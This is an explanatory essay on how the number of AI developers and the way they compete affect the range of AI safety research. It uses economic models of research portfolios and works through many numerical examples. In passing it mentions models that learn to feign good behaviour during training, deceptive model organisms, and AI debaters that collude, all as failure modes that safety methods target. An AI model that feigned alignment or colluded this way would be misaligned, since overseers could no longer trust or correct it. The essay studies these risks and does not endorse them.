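# How Market Structure Affects the Range of AI Safety Research

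## What is a diverse range of safety research, and why might the number of developers matter?

The companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also research how to make those models safe. They take many approaches, based on different ideas about what could go wrong and how to stop it. Nobody knows in advance which of these ideas will turn out to be right, so it matters how many are being tried. Economists have long asked whether an industry with several competing firms explores more approaches to a problem than an industry with one dominant firm, and the same question applies to AI developers and their safety research.

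Safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and not cause large-scale harm. Alignment research is the part concerned with what the systems aim at. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted safety research into eleven directions, and five of them illustrate the range. Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways to let people supervise AI work that they cannot fully judge on their own, because a system trained on mistaken judgements may learn to produce answers that merely look right. Researchers on mechanistic interpretability try to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can read, so that a harmful plan does not stay hidden behind good behaviour. Robustness research tries to keep behaviour steady on strange inputs, where a model that passed its ordinary tests might do something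 nobody intended. Safety evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, so that developers do not release a system without knowing what harm it could do. Researchers on AI control try to limit the damage a model could do if it has bad aims despite every attempt to give it good ones.

Market structure means how many developers there are, how large each is, and how strongly they compete. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002) defines a project as a level of effort along one research path. A research portfolio is the set of projects under way, in one firm or in the whole industry. A portfolio's variety is the number or share of possible directions that at least one developer pursues, while duplication is effort by two or more developers on the same direction. Suppose three developers run four projects each. If no projects overlap, the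 industry covers twelve directions. If all three developers pick the same four, it covers only four, and two thirds of the projects repeat a direction already covered.

Any count of research directions depends on how they are defined. The category that Delaney and colleagues call "enhancing human feedback" includes AI systems that grade other AI systems, debates between two systems before a human judge, and a scheme in which a person with many AI assistants trains the next, stronger assistant. These could count as one direction or three. The definition matters less if one also considers correlation, or how much projects tend to succeed or fail together.

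### Why variety has value

Imagine that each direction has a 10% chance of producing a method that makes advanced AI safe, and that one such method is enough. There is money for five projects. If the projects go to five different directions with independent prospects, the chance that all five fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.41.

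If the same money instead funds five projects in one direction, and all five succeed or fail with the same idea, the chance of success stays at 10%.

Most real portfolios lie between these two. Five teams on one direction will differ in skill and detail, so their chance of at least one success is somewhat above 10%. The chance for five different directions is somewhat below 41%, because they may share a premise. For example, all five might depend on people being able to judge an AI's output more easily than they could produce it. Suppose this premise has an even chance of being true, and each direction has a 20% chance of working if it is true and no chance if it is false. Each direction still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops to 34%. If the premise instead has a one-in-five chance of being true, and each direction has a 50% chance of working when it is,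 the figure drops to 19%, about the same as for two independent directions.

Correlation can also be negative. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) points out that in basic research sometimes only one approach is right, and nobody knows beforehand which. One team's success then rules out the others', so the five 10% chances add up to a 50% chance that some team succeeds.

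Different safety research directions may share premises. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assess seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. They argue that training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor are all vulnerable to the same five conditions. These include a model that learns early in its training to feign good behaviour, and tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce. A developer with a team on each of these three techniques would therefore have little variety in its research. Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiment. Still, even if some entries in their table are wrong, a list of research directions can overstate the range of ideas behind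 it.

Splitting a budget among five projects may also leave each too small to make progress. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. Concentration would be the better choice if spending the whole budget on one direction raised its chance of success above that, and Dasgupta and Maskin make this exception for research with strong returns to scale. The case for spreading out is strongest where extra money on one direction soon stops helping.

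### Where the example falls short

The 41% figure is based on the assumption that one success is enough. Economists usually make this assumption in their models. In Dasgupta and Maskin, society benefits only from the better of two research teams' results. In Farrell and colleagues, a firm's production cost is the lowest cost that any of its projects achieves. This makes sense for manufacturing, since a factory uses only the best method it has, but it suits AI safety less well.

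Safety may require several successes at once. If it takes working methods from at least two of the five directions, the chance of success falls from 41% to about 8%. If it takes all five, the chance is one in 100,000. Five projects on a single direction would have no chance in either case, so variety matters more under this assumption, even though the overall outlook is much worse.

According to Dung and Mai, researchers used to look for a single solution to the alignment problem, but many now speak of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can hold when another fails. In their example, a single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that they fail independently and any one of them is sufficient. If all ten fail in the same circumstances, the risk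 is 10%, ten times that of the single better technique. The 41% example uses the same arithmetic, but for research that may or may not succeed rather than for methods already in use.

Progress in one direction may also make another more useful. Some researchers deliberately build small models that display deception or other bad behaviour, called model organisms, and use them to test whether other safety techniques work. A model organism is valuable mainly for the other research it helps. Dung and Mai find that debate similarly complements representation engineering, a technique for finding and changing the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Debate could expose a deceptive model but breaks down if the debaters collude, while representation engineering could withstand collusion but breaks down if the model is deceptive. On their account, the two together would cover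 almost every failure condition on the list if they are compatible. Nobody has yet shown that they are.

Farrell and colleagues deliberately exclude such complementarities because these would create economies of scope, which are savings from doing several kinds of research in one organisation. The omission matters for AI safety because economies of scope favour a large developer that can move people and findings between teams, unless competing developers publish enough for outsiders to combine their results.

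Finally, duplication is not always wasteful. Dasgupta and Maskin see no added value in making the same discovery a second or third time, but they say in a footnote that independent confirmation is different. Confirmation is valuable in safety research because a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe may release it. It works best when developers test in different ways. Suppose that one developer's test passes a faulty safety method one time in five. If a second developer also tests the method, and its errors are independent, the chance that both tests pass it is one in twenty-five. If the second developer repeats the first one's procedure, with the same blind spots, the chance is still one in five.

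### Why one organization might not be enough

One developer with the combined budget of the three in the earlier example could run the same twelve projects and make sure that no two were alike. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz raise this objection to the common assumption that more developers means more approaches. They ask "why can't a single organization do everything a group of firms can do", and also coordinate its work where that helps. Part of the popular intuition comes from models in which every firm runs exactly one project, so an industry with more firms has more projects by construction. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz objected to this in 1987, and their objection is right for AI because each large developer works on several directions at once.

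The literature suggests several answers, and they do not all point the same way.

- A single organization might in fact do as much, since Sah and Stiglitz showed that under fierce price competition the total number of projects does not depend on the number of firms.
- It might be able to and not want to, because of the replacement effect: a firm that already earns monopoly profit gains less from an innovation, part of the new profit merely replacing the old.
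- Competitors might crowd into the same directions, because a winner-takes-all reward leads rivals to choose projects that are too similar, as Dasgupta and Maskin argue.
- A firm might enter a direction mainly to stop a rival from succeeding there, which is called pre-emption and can produce more variety than is useful.
- Exploratory safety research might go short because its benefits spill over to others who do not pay for it, a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats as likely and that one joint effort could ease.
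- Competition might leave less for safety of any kind, since in the model of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed.
- A single organization might pass every proposal through the same managers with the same convictions, so that an idea they reject has nowhere else to go.

Several of these can be true together, and their relative strength is an empirical matter.

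The number of researchers or companies is a poor measure of variety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that searched for ways to correct known alignment failures. The study sorted the agents' proposed methods into seven to ten families for each failure and measured how evenly the proposals were spread. On a scale where 1 means an equal share for every family, the teams stayed near 0.5 and drifted slightly downwards, converging on one training method for each failure. They reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. The study attributes this to early exploration, but the evidence for this is thin, since early gains come easily in most searches and the spread of ideas hardly changed. The results do show that many agents searching in parallel can converge on the same method.

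*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews research that found that language models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. This finding concerns how models behave, not what research their developers plan, but it suggests that counting companies could overstate the diversity of their research.

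### What the existing models cover

No one seems to have published a model of what determines the variety of AI safety research. The closest models cover either the amount of safety work or the variety of something else.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, varies the number of developers and finds that each races harder as the number grows. The model treats safety as a single stock of knowledge, S, and the risk of catastrophe at any moment is proportional to e⁻ˢ. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of safety research cuts the risk at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, whether the year went into one research direction or ten. Effort on safety is also fixed, so developers in the model decide only how fast to go. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan asks whether extra computing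 power for safety should be taken from customers or from research on more capable models. That model has one developer under a regulator and the same single stock of knowledge, so it also deals with the amount of safety research and not its range.

Some research has studied variety among AI products. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models how developers divide their investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding. Similar developers can end up with similar models, but lasting differences in what each developer does well can keep their models different. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) finds that competitive markets select for diverse models. Neither result applies directly to safety research, because a developer attracts customers by being better than its rivals at coding or by offering something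 they lack, and it is much less clear what it gains by working on a neglected safety direction.

Policy writing on the number of developers also focuses mostly on issues other than the range of safety research. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) sets out the argument that competitors may skimp on safety research, while a monopoly by one responsible developer would give society time to respond. Forethought, a research organization, weighs racing, information security and the concentration of power in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), and tentatively opposes a single project. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few firms build nearly identical technology with the same blind spots. His subject is commercial AI, but the worry about shared blind spots applies at least as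 well to safety.

Anyone who wants an answer therefore has to combine the general economics of research portfolios with models of AI development that address how much safety work gets done. They also have to check at each step whether the assumptions suit a field in which one success may not be enough.

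## Could one developer pursue as many directions as several competitors?

A single developer would run as many safety projects as several competitors only if it had as much to gain from each extra project as they do. *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1987) gives conditions under which an industry runs the same total number of projects regardless of how many firms it has or whether they are equal in size. In the paper's model, each firm can run as many projects as it likes, so any advantage of competition has to come from how firms profit when research succeeds.

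### Why the number of firms can drop out

Farrell and colleagues give a simple version of the result. In it, several firms sell an identical product, compete only on price, and start with the same production cost. Each can pay for research projects that might lower this cost. A project either succeeds, which cuts the firm's cost to a fixed lower level, or fails and changes nothing. Projects succeed or fail independently. There are so many possible projects that no two firms choose the same one, so the number of projects equals the industry's variety. A firm that succeeds keeps its method secret, so rivals cannot copy it, but they can use any method they discover themselves.

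Under price competition, a firm makes a profit only if it succeeds and all its rivals fail. A firm that succeeds alone can slightly undercut the others and still profit on every sale. If two or more firms succeed, they undercut each other until the price equals their new, lower cost, and none of them makes a profit. If no firm succeeds, competition again leaves them all without profit.

Now suppose a firm is considering one more project. The project adds to the firm's profit only if it succeeds and every other project in the industry fails. That includes the firm's own projects, because a firm that already has the cheaper method gains nothing from finding it again. Firms keep adding projects until the total, K, satisfies

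ρ(1 − ρ)ᴷ⁻¹π ≥ m ≥ ρ(1 − ρ)ᴷπ.

Here ρ is the chance that a project succeeds, π is the prize for being the only firm to succeed, and m is the cost of a project. The left-hand inequality means that the last project was worth its cost, and the right-hand one means that another would not be.

If each project costs 5 and has a 10% chance of winning a prize of 100, the first project has an expected value of 10. The second is worth 9, because it matters only if the first fails. The seventh is worth 5.3, which still covers its cost, but an eighth would be worth only 4.8. The industry therefore runs seven projects. Seven firms could run one each, three firms could run three, two and two, or one firm could run all seven while its rivals run none. In every case, an eighth project would matter only if the other seven failed, regardless of who owned them.

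The chance of at least one success is 52% in all these cases, but customers are better off if the projects belong to different firms. If seven firms run one project each, there is a 15% chance that two or more succeed, which would lower the price. If one firm owns all seven projects, a second success benefits neither the firm nor its customers.

The result depends on strong assumptions, three of which Gilbert (2006) lists in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. The value of being the only firm to succeed must not depend on how many firms there are. Success must be worth nothing to a firm if a rival also succeeds, and a second success must be worth nothing to a firm that already has one. Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the Invariance of Market Innovation*, disputes Sah and Stiglitz's claim that their result holds in a wide range of situations.

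### Does the result cover a single firm?

A firm can run all of the industry's projects without being a monopolist. In the example above, it still has rivals, which hold down the price until somebody innovates. The firm that innovates starts with no profit, so everything it earns from the innovation is a gain. A monopolist gains less because the innovation replaces profit it was already earning, which is called the replacement effect.

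The economist Kenneth Arrow described this effect in 1962, and Jean Tirole later named it. As Gilbert explains, Arrow compared a monopolist that faces no competition, even from new inventions, with an inventor in a competitive industry who has exclusive rights to a cheaper production method. Arrow found that the monopolist always gains less from the invention.

In an example from Farrell and colleagues, a monopolist gains about half as much from an innovation as a competitive firm would. Customers buy 80 − p units at a price of p, and the innovation cuts the cost of each unit from 10 to 6. Under price competition, the price starts at 10 and customers buy 70 units. If only one firm innovates, it can keep the price just below 10 and earn about 4 on each unit, or about 280 in total. A monopolist would charge 45 before the innovation, sell 35 units and earn 1,225. Afterwards it would charge 43,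 sell 37 units and earn 1,369, a gain of 144.

If each project again costs 5 and has a 10% chance of success, the competitive industry would run about 16 projects and the monopolist about 10, counting fractions of a project. Sah and Stiglitz's result still holds for two or more competing firms, but here it does not extend to a monopolist.

The gap arises because the monopolist sells fewer units at its high price, so it saves money on fewer units. If customers would buy 70 units at any price up to some limit, the monopolist would also sell 70 and gain 280, and it would run as many projects as the competitors. So the replacement effect does not always reduce the number of projects.

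The smaller prize leads a firm to run fewer projects, but not smaller ones. Farrell and colleagues assume that each project has a fixed starting cost and that extra effort raises its chance of success by less and less. A firm then does best by putting into each project the amount of effort that gives the highest chance of success per dollar, and that amount doesn't depend on the size of the prize. They also show that a monopolist with a fixed research budget would divide it among projects just as a social planner would, since both want the highest chance that at least one project succeeds. On these assumptions, a dominant developer might spend too little on research, but it would divide its budget well.

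Shrinking the prize matters less when the prize is large. With a 10% chance of success per project, halving the prize removes six or seven projects, as long as the smaller prize still supports at least one. If each project costs 5, a prize of 100 supports seven projects, while a prize of 50 supports one at most. A prize of 10,000 supports 51, and half of that still supports 44. A single developer that expected enormous gains from safety research might therefore pursue nearly as many projects as several competitors would, but it might do almost nothing in a direction that would raise its profit only slightly.

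Arrow's argument concerns cheaper ways to make the same product, and it can fail for new products. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist can have more reason to innovate than a firm that would have to compete with the seller of the old product. In the paper's model, this happens exactly when the new product is of higher quality. The monopolist has an advantage because it can sell both products and set their prices together. A safer AI system that a developer sells alongside its existing one might fit this case. But Gilbert notes that if the new system makes the old one obsolete, the competitor again has the greater incentive.

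All these calculations assume that a single firm can run many different projects if it wants to, which may be hard in practice. Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, wanted to develop microprocessors with reduced and complex instruction sets at the same time, but Intel eventually dropped the reduced-set design because pursuing both was too difficult. Gilbert uses the story to argue that counting projects misses the hunches that independent researchers develop and that one organization struggles to reproduce. This is one anecdote, however, and large AI developers already work on several safety directions. Farrell and colleagues separately model one possible obstacle inside firms, the number of managers who must approve a project.

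### When more than one firm can profit

The invariance result also fails if two successful firms can both make money. Suppose the prize is still 100 and each project still costs 5 and has a 10% chance of success, but two firms earn 40 each when both succeed. The industry now runs nine projects, five in one firm and four in the other, while a single firm with a prize of 100 would run seven. For the firm with five projects, success is worth about 79 on average, because there is a 66% chance that its rival's four projects all fail. Its fifth project matters only if its first four fail, which also has a 66% chance, so the project is worth 0.1 × 0.66 × 79, or 5.2, just enough to cover its cost.

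*Competition, Mergers, and R&D Diversity* (Gilbert, 2019) proves that a merger of the only two firms lowers the chance of discovery if shared success pays something but less than sole success. This holds even if the firms have no existing profits to lose, so the result does not depend on the replacement effect. The effect of a merger shrinks quickly as the number of firms grows. In one of Gilbert's examples, going from four firms to three lowers the chance of discovery only from 69.5% to 67.3%.

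More rivals can also reduce research. Gilbert shows that this happens if successful firms can profit only when there are at most two of them, and each project is very likely to succeed. With a third or fourth firm, too many are likely to succeed for any to profit, so all of them do less research.

Farrell and colleagues then consider a price cartel, in which firms agree on a price but still compete in research. Customers buy a fixed total quantity, and each firm supplies an equal share. A rival's success does not affect a firm's sales or price, so each firm considers only what a cheaper method would save on its own share. Adding firms creates more separate research programmes but leaves each firm with a smaller share and so less reason to invest.

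Either force can be stronger, so one firm may run more or fewer projects than several firms would in total. If the cheaper method would save 150 when used by the whole industry, with the same project cost and chance of success as before, one firm would run 11 projects, while two firms would run four each, or eight in total. If the method would save 1,000, the total rises from 29 projects with one firm to 44 with two and 72 with eight, then drops to 45 with fifteen.

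Farrell and colleagues find that greater variety does not make society better off in their cartel, because expected welfare never rises with the number of firms. If there are eight firms and the cheaper method could save 1,000 in total, at least one firm will almost certainly find it. But each firm has only a 61% chance of finding it, and those that fail keep using the old method. The expected saving is therefore about 613, before research costs of 360. A single firm would run only 29 projects, at a cost of 145, but would apply any success to all of its output and save about 953 on average.

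Licensing would restore the invariance result if a firm that succeeded alone could charge the others the full value of its method, and if competition between two successful firms would drive the licence fee to zero. A sole successful firm would then earn the method's value to the whole industry, and a second success would again be worth nothing. Farrell and colleagues assume that secrecy rules out licensing, since it is difficult to sell information without revealing it first.

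**Competition in quantities.** In another common model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the total determines the price. A firm with lower costs earns more than its rivals, but a rival's success does not wipe out its profit. Farrell and colleagues apply this model to the example with demand of 80 − p and costs that fall from 10 to 6. Each project costs 5 and has a 10% chance of success. Solving their equations, with fractions of a project allowed, gives these figures:

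| Number of firms | Total projects | Projects per firm | Chance that at least one firm succeeds | Chance that a given firm succeeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 85% | 61% |
| 4 | 23.5 | 5.9 | 92% | 46% |
| 6 | 22.3 | 3.7 | 90% | 32% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 2.2 | 85% | 21% |

The total number of projects rises at first as firms are added, because a firm can profit even if others also succeed. It later falls because each firm sells less and so gains less from a cost reduction. The total peaks at four firms, although five would run almost exactly as many projects. Most of the increase comes from adding the second firm.

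Welfare, here meaning profits plus the benefit to customers, is highest with six firms. Adding firms raises the average production cost, and beyond four firms it also reduces the number of projects. But competition lowers prices, and up to six firms that benefit outweighs the losses. Gilbert describes a similar tension in a 1980 model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, in which more firms spend more on research in total but each reduces its costs by less.

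These results apply when firms can use their own discoveries whatever their rivals find. With patents, a firm might also pursue a direction to keep a rival out of it. Farrell and colleagues treat that case separately.

### Which model is closest to safety research?

The winner-takes-all model is a poor match for most safety research. A developer still benefits from making its own systems reliable after a competitor has done so, because it may avoid an accident, a lawsuit or a ban. The second developer's success would be worthless only if customers cared only about which system was safest and competition between two equally safe developers would eliminate their profits.

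Quantity competition is a closer fit when safety is a condition for selling, as when a regulator approves a system only if its developer can show that it is safe. A developer that wins approval alone has the market to itself. If two developers win approval, both make money, though less than either would alone. The numbers in Farrell and colleagues' example still do not apply, because they describe savings on each unit sold. The number of firms they find best for welfare also depends on lower prices for customers and does not account for harm to people who never buy the product.

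The cartel model assumes that firms fix prices, but its research incentives also apply to a developer that must pay for harm caused by its own systems and whose sales do not depend on whether its rivals have solved the same problem. Such a developer considers only its own share of the possible harm. Splitting the industry into more developers creates more research programmes, but each developer has less potential harm to prevent.

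The replacement effect can also reverse if safety research protects existing profit. Suppose a single developer earns 200 and would lose all of it without regulatory approval. Its prize for success is then the full 200. If each project costs 5 and has a 10% chance of success, the developer would run 14 of them.

With two developers in the same market, each would earn 70 if both won approval. If one fails and its customers move to the other, the successful developer earns 200. This gives each a strong reason to succeed, and together they run 18 projects. If customers do not move, perhaps because the developers serve different countries, each can earn only 70 and runs four projects, for a total of eight. The comparison with a single developer therefore depends on how much a developer gains when its rival fails. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI safety.

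None of these models suits a catastrophe that harms everyone. If a single unsafe system is enough to cause the disaster, one developer's success may be worth little unless the others succeed too. A rival's success would then make a developer's own success more valuable, whereas in the models it lowers that value or leaves it unchanged. Each developer might therefore invest heavily if it expected the others to do so, and very little if it expected them to fail.

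The models also assume one success is enough. If safety requires two different methods, it matters who finds them. Suppose an industry runs 14 projects, each with an independent 10% chance of producing one of the methods, and any two successes are enough. If one developer runs all 14, it has a 42% chance of finding at least two. If two developers run seven each and keep their results secret, the chance that at least one of them finds two is only 28%. The chance is lower because sometimes each developer finds one method and neither has both. Two competitors could overcome this disadvantage by running more projects, or by publishing their successes so that others could combine them.

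## Do competitors spread out or crowd into the same directions?

The models in the previous section assume that no two firms choose the same project. In practice, several developers could spend heavily on safety research and still all work on the same few directions. US regulators had a similar worry about the defense industry in 1998, when the Department of Justice blocked a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that would have cut the number of firms supplying military aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. According to *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), officials' main concern was that two firms would try fewer approaches than three. They worried less about the amount of research spending, because most of it came from the Department of Defense.

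Letina's paper provides a model for judging this concern. Firms in the model choose which directions to pursue as well as how many, and they can choose the same ones as their competitors.

### How cost determines who pursues what

The model has a continuous range of directions, and exactly one of them leads to the innovation. All are equally likely to be right and differ only in cost. Each firm picks any set of directions without seeing what its rivals pick. Every firm that paid for the right direction gets the innovation, and no other firm does. There are no patents, and firms learn nothing from each other's research. The firms then compete to sell their products. In the main version of the model, the innovation is drastic, meaning that a firm without it cannot compete with a firm that has it.

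Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), in *Research Joint Ventures*, write out a version with two firms. Let θ be a direction's position between 0, the cheapest, and 1, the costliest, and let C(θ) be its cost. A firm's profit is π(own result, rival's result), where I stands for having the innovation and 0 for not having it. If firms can borrow without interest, two cut-offs describe what they do:

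C(θ₁) = π(I,0) − π(0,0)

C(θ₂) = π(I,I) − π(0,I).

The cut-off θ₁ is the costliest direction a firm would pursue if its rival stayed out. The right-hand side is what the firm gains by being the only one to succeed. The cut-off θ₂ is the costliest direction a firm would pursue if its rival pursued it too. The firm gains less in that case because the two firms would have to compete using the same innovation, so θ₂ lies below θ₁.

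Both firms therefore pursue every direction that costs less than θ₂, since each is worth its cost whatever the rival does. Neither firm pursues a direction that costs more than θ₁. Exactly one firm pursues each direction between the two cut-offs, because either firm would gain by dropping a direction that both pursued or taking up one that neither pursued.

To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 directions, each with a 1% chance of being right, and their costs rise evenly from almost 0 to 1. Each firm earns 10 if neither has the innovation and 30 if both do. If only one firm has it, that firm earns 90 and its rival earns nothing. Succeeding therefore gains a firm 80 if its rival fails (90 − 10) and 30 if its rival also succeeds (30 − 0).

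With a 1% chance of success, these gains are worth 0.8 and 0.3 per direction. Both firms pursue the 30 directions that cost up to 0.3. Only one firm pursues each of the next 50, which cost up to 0.8, and neither pursues the last 20. Together, the firms cover 80% of the directions and duplicate 30%.

Now suppose one firm owns the whole industry. It earns 30 before the innovation, more than the two competitors' combined 20, because no rival undercuts its price. With the innovation it would earn 90, a gain of 60, or 0.6 per direction. It therefore covers 60% of the directions and duplicates none. The replacement effect makes it stop earlier than the competitors.

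Exactly one direction is right, so the chance of finding it equals the share of directions covered, which is 80% for the competitors and 60% for the single owner. The competitors also spend about twice as much, 37 compared with 18. About three quarters of the extra spending goes to the 20 additional directions, and the rest goes to duplication.

In the model, a firm weighs the cost of a direction against its chance of being right, so half the usual chance has the same effect as twice the cost. Unlikely directions therefore tend to attract one firm or none, while all firms pursue the cheap and promising ones.

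### More firms or fiercer competition

With more than two firms, the number of firms pursuing a direction falls in steps as its cost rises. Suppose a third firm joins the example, and each firm gains 10 if all three succeed. All three would pursue the 10 cheapest directions, two would pursue each of the next 20, and one would pursue each remaining direction up to the highest cut-off.

Letina shows that after a merger, variety and duplication each either fall or stay the same. Going from three firms to two removes one of the steps. The merger may also raise the profit that firms earn without the innovation, which gives them less reason to innovate. If that profit rises from 5 to 10, the gain from succeeding alone drops from 85 to 80, and so does the number of directions covered. Variety stays the same if competition leaves firms with no profit both before and after the merger. Letina adds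 that the result may not hold if the merger makes the firms more efficient.

Letina also finds that, with the number of firms fixed, more intense competition increases variety and reduces duplication. The paper counts any outside change that lowers firms' profits as an increase in intensity. Suppose customers in the two-firm example become quicker to switch suppliers. Each firm now earns 5 if neither has the innovation and 15 if both have it. A firm that succeeds alone still earns 90, because its rival cannot compete. The two gains are now 85 and 15, so the firms cover 85 directions and duplicate only 15. Their total spending rises only from 37 to 38, so the shift would be hard to detect from research budgets alone.

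Adding a developer can therefore have the opposite effect on duplication from making the existing developers compete harder. In the winner-takes-all case from the previous section, where competition is most intense, firms that share the innovation earn nothing from it, and no direction attracts more than one firm.

The effect of a takeover may also depend on who buys whom. *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* (Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel, 2024) studies how established firms and start-ups choose projects, and finds that prohibiting acquisitions never increases innovation overall and may reduce it. A rule that blocks mergers between large developers to protect variety might therefore do harm if it also stopped them from buying start-ups.

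### Do rivals know what the others are doing?

In the two-firm example, each of the 50 directions in the middle is pursued by only one firm, but the model does not determine which. Brunner and colleagues show that every way of dividing these directions between the firms gives the industry the same chance of success. In their analysis, if one firm can borrow slightly more cheaply, the least risky outcome for firms unsure of each other's plans is that this firm pursues all 80 directions and the other pursues only the cheapest 30.

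Every direction in the smaller portfolio is also in the larger one, but without the second firm, the first would be a monopolist and would cover only 60 directions. A rival can therefore widen a firm's research without doing anything original itself, and comparing developers' lists of projects could miss this effect.

All of this assumes that the firms somehow divide the middle directions between them. Letina reports that the general structure still holds when firms may choose at random, but the benefit of competition can be much smaller. Suppose neither firm in the example knows which of the middle directions the other will take, so each enters them with some probability. In equilibrium, each firm has a 50% chance of entering a direction that costs 0.55, so there is a 25% chance that both pursue it and a 25% chance that neither does. Of the 100 directions, the firms would cover about 63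 on average and duplicate about 46. They would cover only three more directions than the single owner, down from 20.

Two developers that keep their research plans secret may both pursue the same direction, or both leave it alone because each expects the other to pursue it. They could avoid much of this waste by publishing their plans.

### Why rivals choose projects that are too similar

Dasgupta and Maskin reach a less favourable conclusion about competition. In their 1987 model, two research teams each choose a project from a line of possibilities. Projects close together on the line tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects, which are far from the middle, cost more. The team with the better result gets the whole prize, which equals the result's full value to society, though it makes no difference to society which team wins.

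Each team has some reason to differ from its rival, because it would have to share the prize if their projects were identical. But the teams still end up closer together than is best for society. When one team moves away, the other becomes more likely to succeed when the first fails. Society gains from this, but the team that moved does not, so it ignores the benefit.

In a simple example with invented numbers, two teams compete for a prize using the same established approach, which has a 50% chance of working. They succeed or fail together. If the approach works, each team is equally likely to win the prize, so each has a 25% chance. One team considers switching to an unusual approach that has an independent 30% chance of working. It would then win in the 15% of cases where only its own approach works, and in half of the 15% where both do. Its chance of winning would drop to 22.5%, so it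 keeps the established approach.

Switching would have raised the chance that at least one approach works from 50% to 65%. The other team would have received all of this benefit. Its chance of winning would have risen from 25% to 42.5%, while the switching team's chance would have fallen slightly.

Teams choose projects that are too similar even when a winner does not earn the full value of its discovery. Dasgupta and Maskin find this in another version of their model, where projects either succeed or fail, all cost the same, and unusual ones are less likely to succeed. If both teams succeed, each still earns something, though less than if it had succeeded alone.

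Winner-takes-all rewards can also push teams towards risky projects. Suppose one team's result will fall between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. Its rival can choose a project with the same range or one with the same average but a range of 3 to 6. The wider range gives the rival a chance of beating even a result of 5. Dasgupta and Maskin show that, unless very good results are too rare, competing teams take more risk than is best for society. Rivals may therefore take too much risk while still pursuing similar ideas.

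None of this shows that a monopolist would do better. Dasgupta and Maskin compare the two teams with an efficient planner and fix the number of teams at two. A single owner would make the same choice as the planner if it kept both teams and earned the full social value of the result, but a real owner could close one of them.

Suppose in the example that the prize is 100 and each team costs 10. A second team using the unusual approach raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points, which is worth 15, so a planner would keep it. If the replacement effect reduces the owner's gain from success to 60, the second team is worth only 9 to the owner, who closes it. The industry then tries only one approach, as it did when the two rivals crowded together.

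### Better than one owner but worse than ideal

Letina's merger result is consistent with Dasgupta and Maskin's result because they rest on different comparisons. Letina compares an industry with more firms to one with fewer, while Dasgupta and Maskin compare two teams with the best that two teams could do. Competition can therefore widen the range of research and still leave it too narrow, with too much duplication.

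The earlier example with 100 directions can show both at once. Suppose society gains 90 from the first success, because customers benefit as well as firms, and another 10 from a second firm's success, because competition then lowers the price. A planner would cover 90 directions and duplicate the cheapest ten.

| Who chooses the projects | Directions covered | Directions duplicated | Research cost |
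|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One owner | 60 | 0 | 18.3 |
| Two competitors | 80 | 30 | 37.1 |
| Two competitors, fiercer competition | 85 | 15 | 37.8 |
| Two competitors that cannot coordinate | 63 | 46 | 32.3 |
| Efficient planner | 90 | 10 | 41.5 |

The competitors cover too little because a firm that succeeds alone does not capture all the value its customers gain. They also duplicate too much, because a second success is worth 30 to the firm that achieves it but only 10 to society. Much of that firm's gain is profit its rival loses.

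Letina derives conditions under which the market duplicates research too much, too little or the right amount. Which of these happens depends partly on how much customers benefit when several firms have the innovation. However, in a large class of models where firms sell the same product and research improves how they make it, the market always invests too little in variety.

### Crowding into the most attractive problems

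Letina's work and Dasgupta and Maskin's work both deal with different ways of reaching one goal. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) studies how a fixed number of researchers divide among many problems, each with its own value. Solving one problem does not make the others worthless. This setup is closer to safety research if, for instance, society needs both a way to oversee AI systems and a way to keep them robust.

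Hopenhayn and Squintani find that competing researchers crowd into the problems with the highest expected return, because a researcher who joins a problem can take part of the reward from those already working on it. Suppose there are two researchers and two problems, worth 100 and 60, and each researcher has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem they choose. If both work on the more valuable problem, they have a 75% chance of solving it and expect 37.5 each. A researcher who switched to the other problem would expect only 30, so both stay.

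If both researchers work on the valuable problem, they produce an expected value of 75, but they would produce 80 if they split up. The second researcher on the valuable problem adds 25 to its expected value and receives 37.5. The other 12.5 comes out of the first researcher's share.

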